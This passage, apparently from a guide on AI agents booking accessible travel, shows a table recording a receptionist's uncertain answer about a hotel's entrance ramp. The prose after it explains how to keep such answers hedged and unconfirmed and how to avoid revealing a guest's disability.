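| Question asked | "How many steps are there between the street and reception?" |
| Answer, word for word | "None, I think. There's a little ramp." |
| Who answered | Receptionist, from memory |
| Date and method | 12 November 2026, by phone |
| Still unknown | Width and slope of the ramp |
| Conflicting entries | None |
| Ask again | After a year, or after building work |

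An agent that stored only "step-free entrance: yes" would omit the "I think" in the hotel's answer and the mention of a ramp, which might be too steep for some wheelchair users. It should mark the field as unconfirmed and ask the hotel for a photograph and the ramp's measurements. If the receptionist contradicts the owner's form, the agent should keep both answers and ask someone to check the entrance in person.

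The agent should also avoid revealing more about the guest than the question requires. One blind participant in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* said that rideshare drivers had cancelled after learning that their passenger was blind. The agent can ask a hotel how many steps it has without describing the guest.
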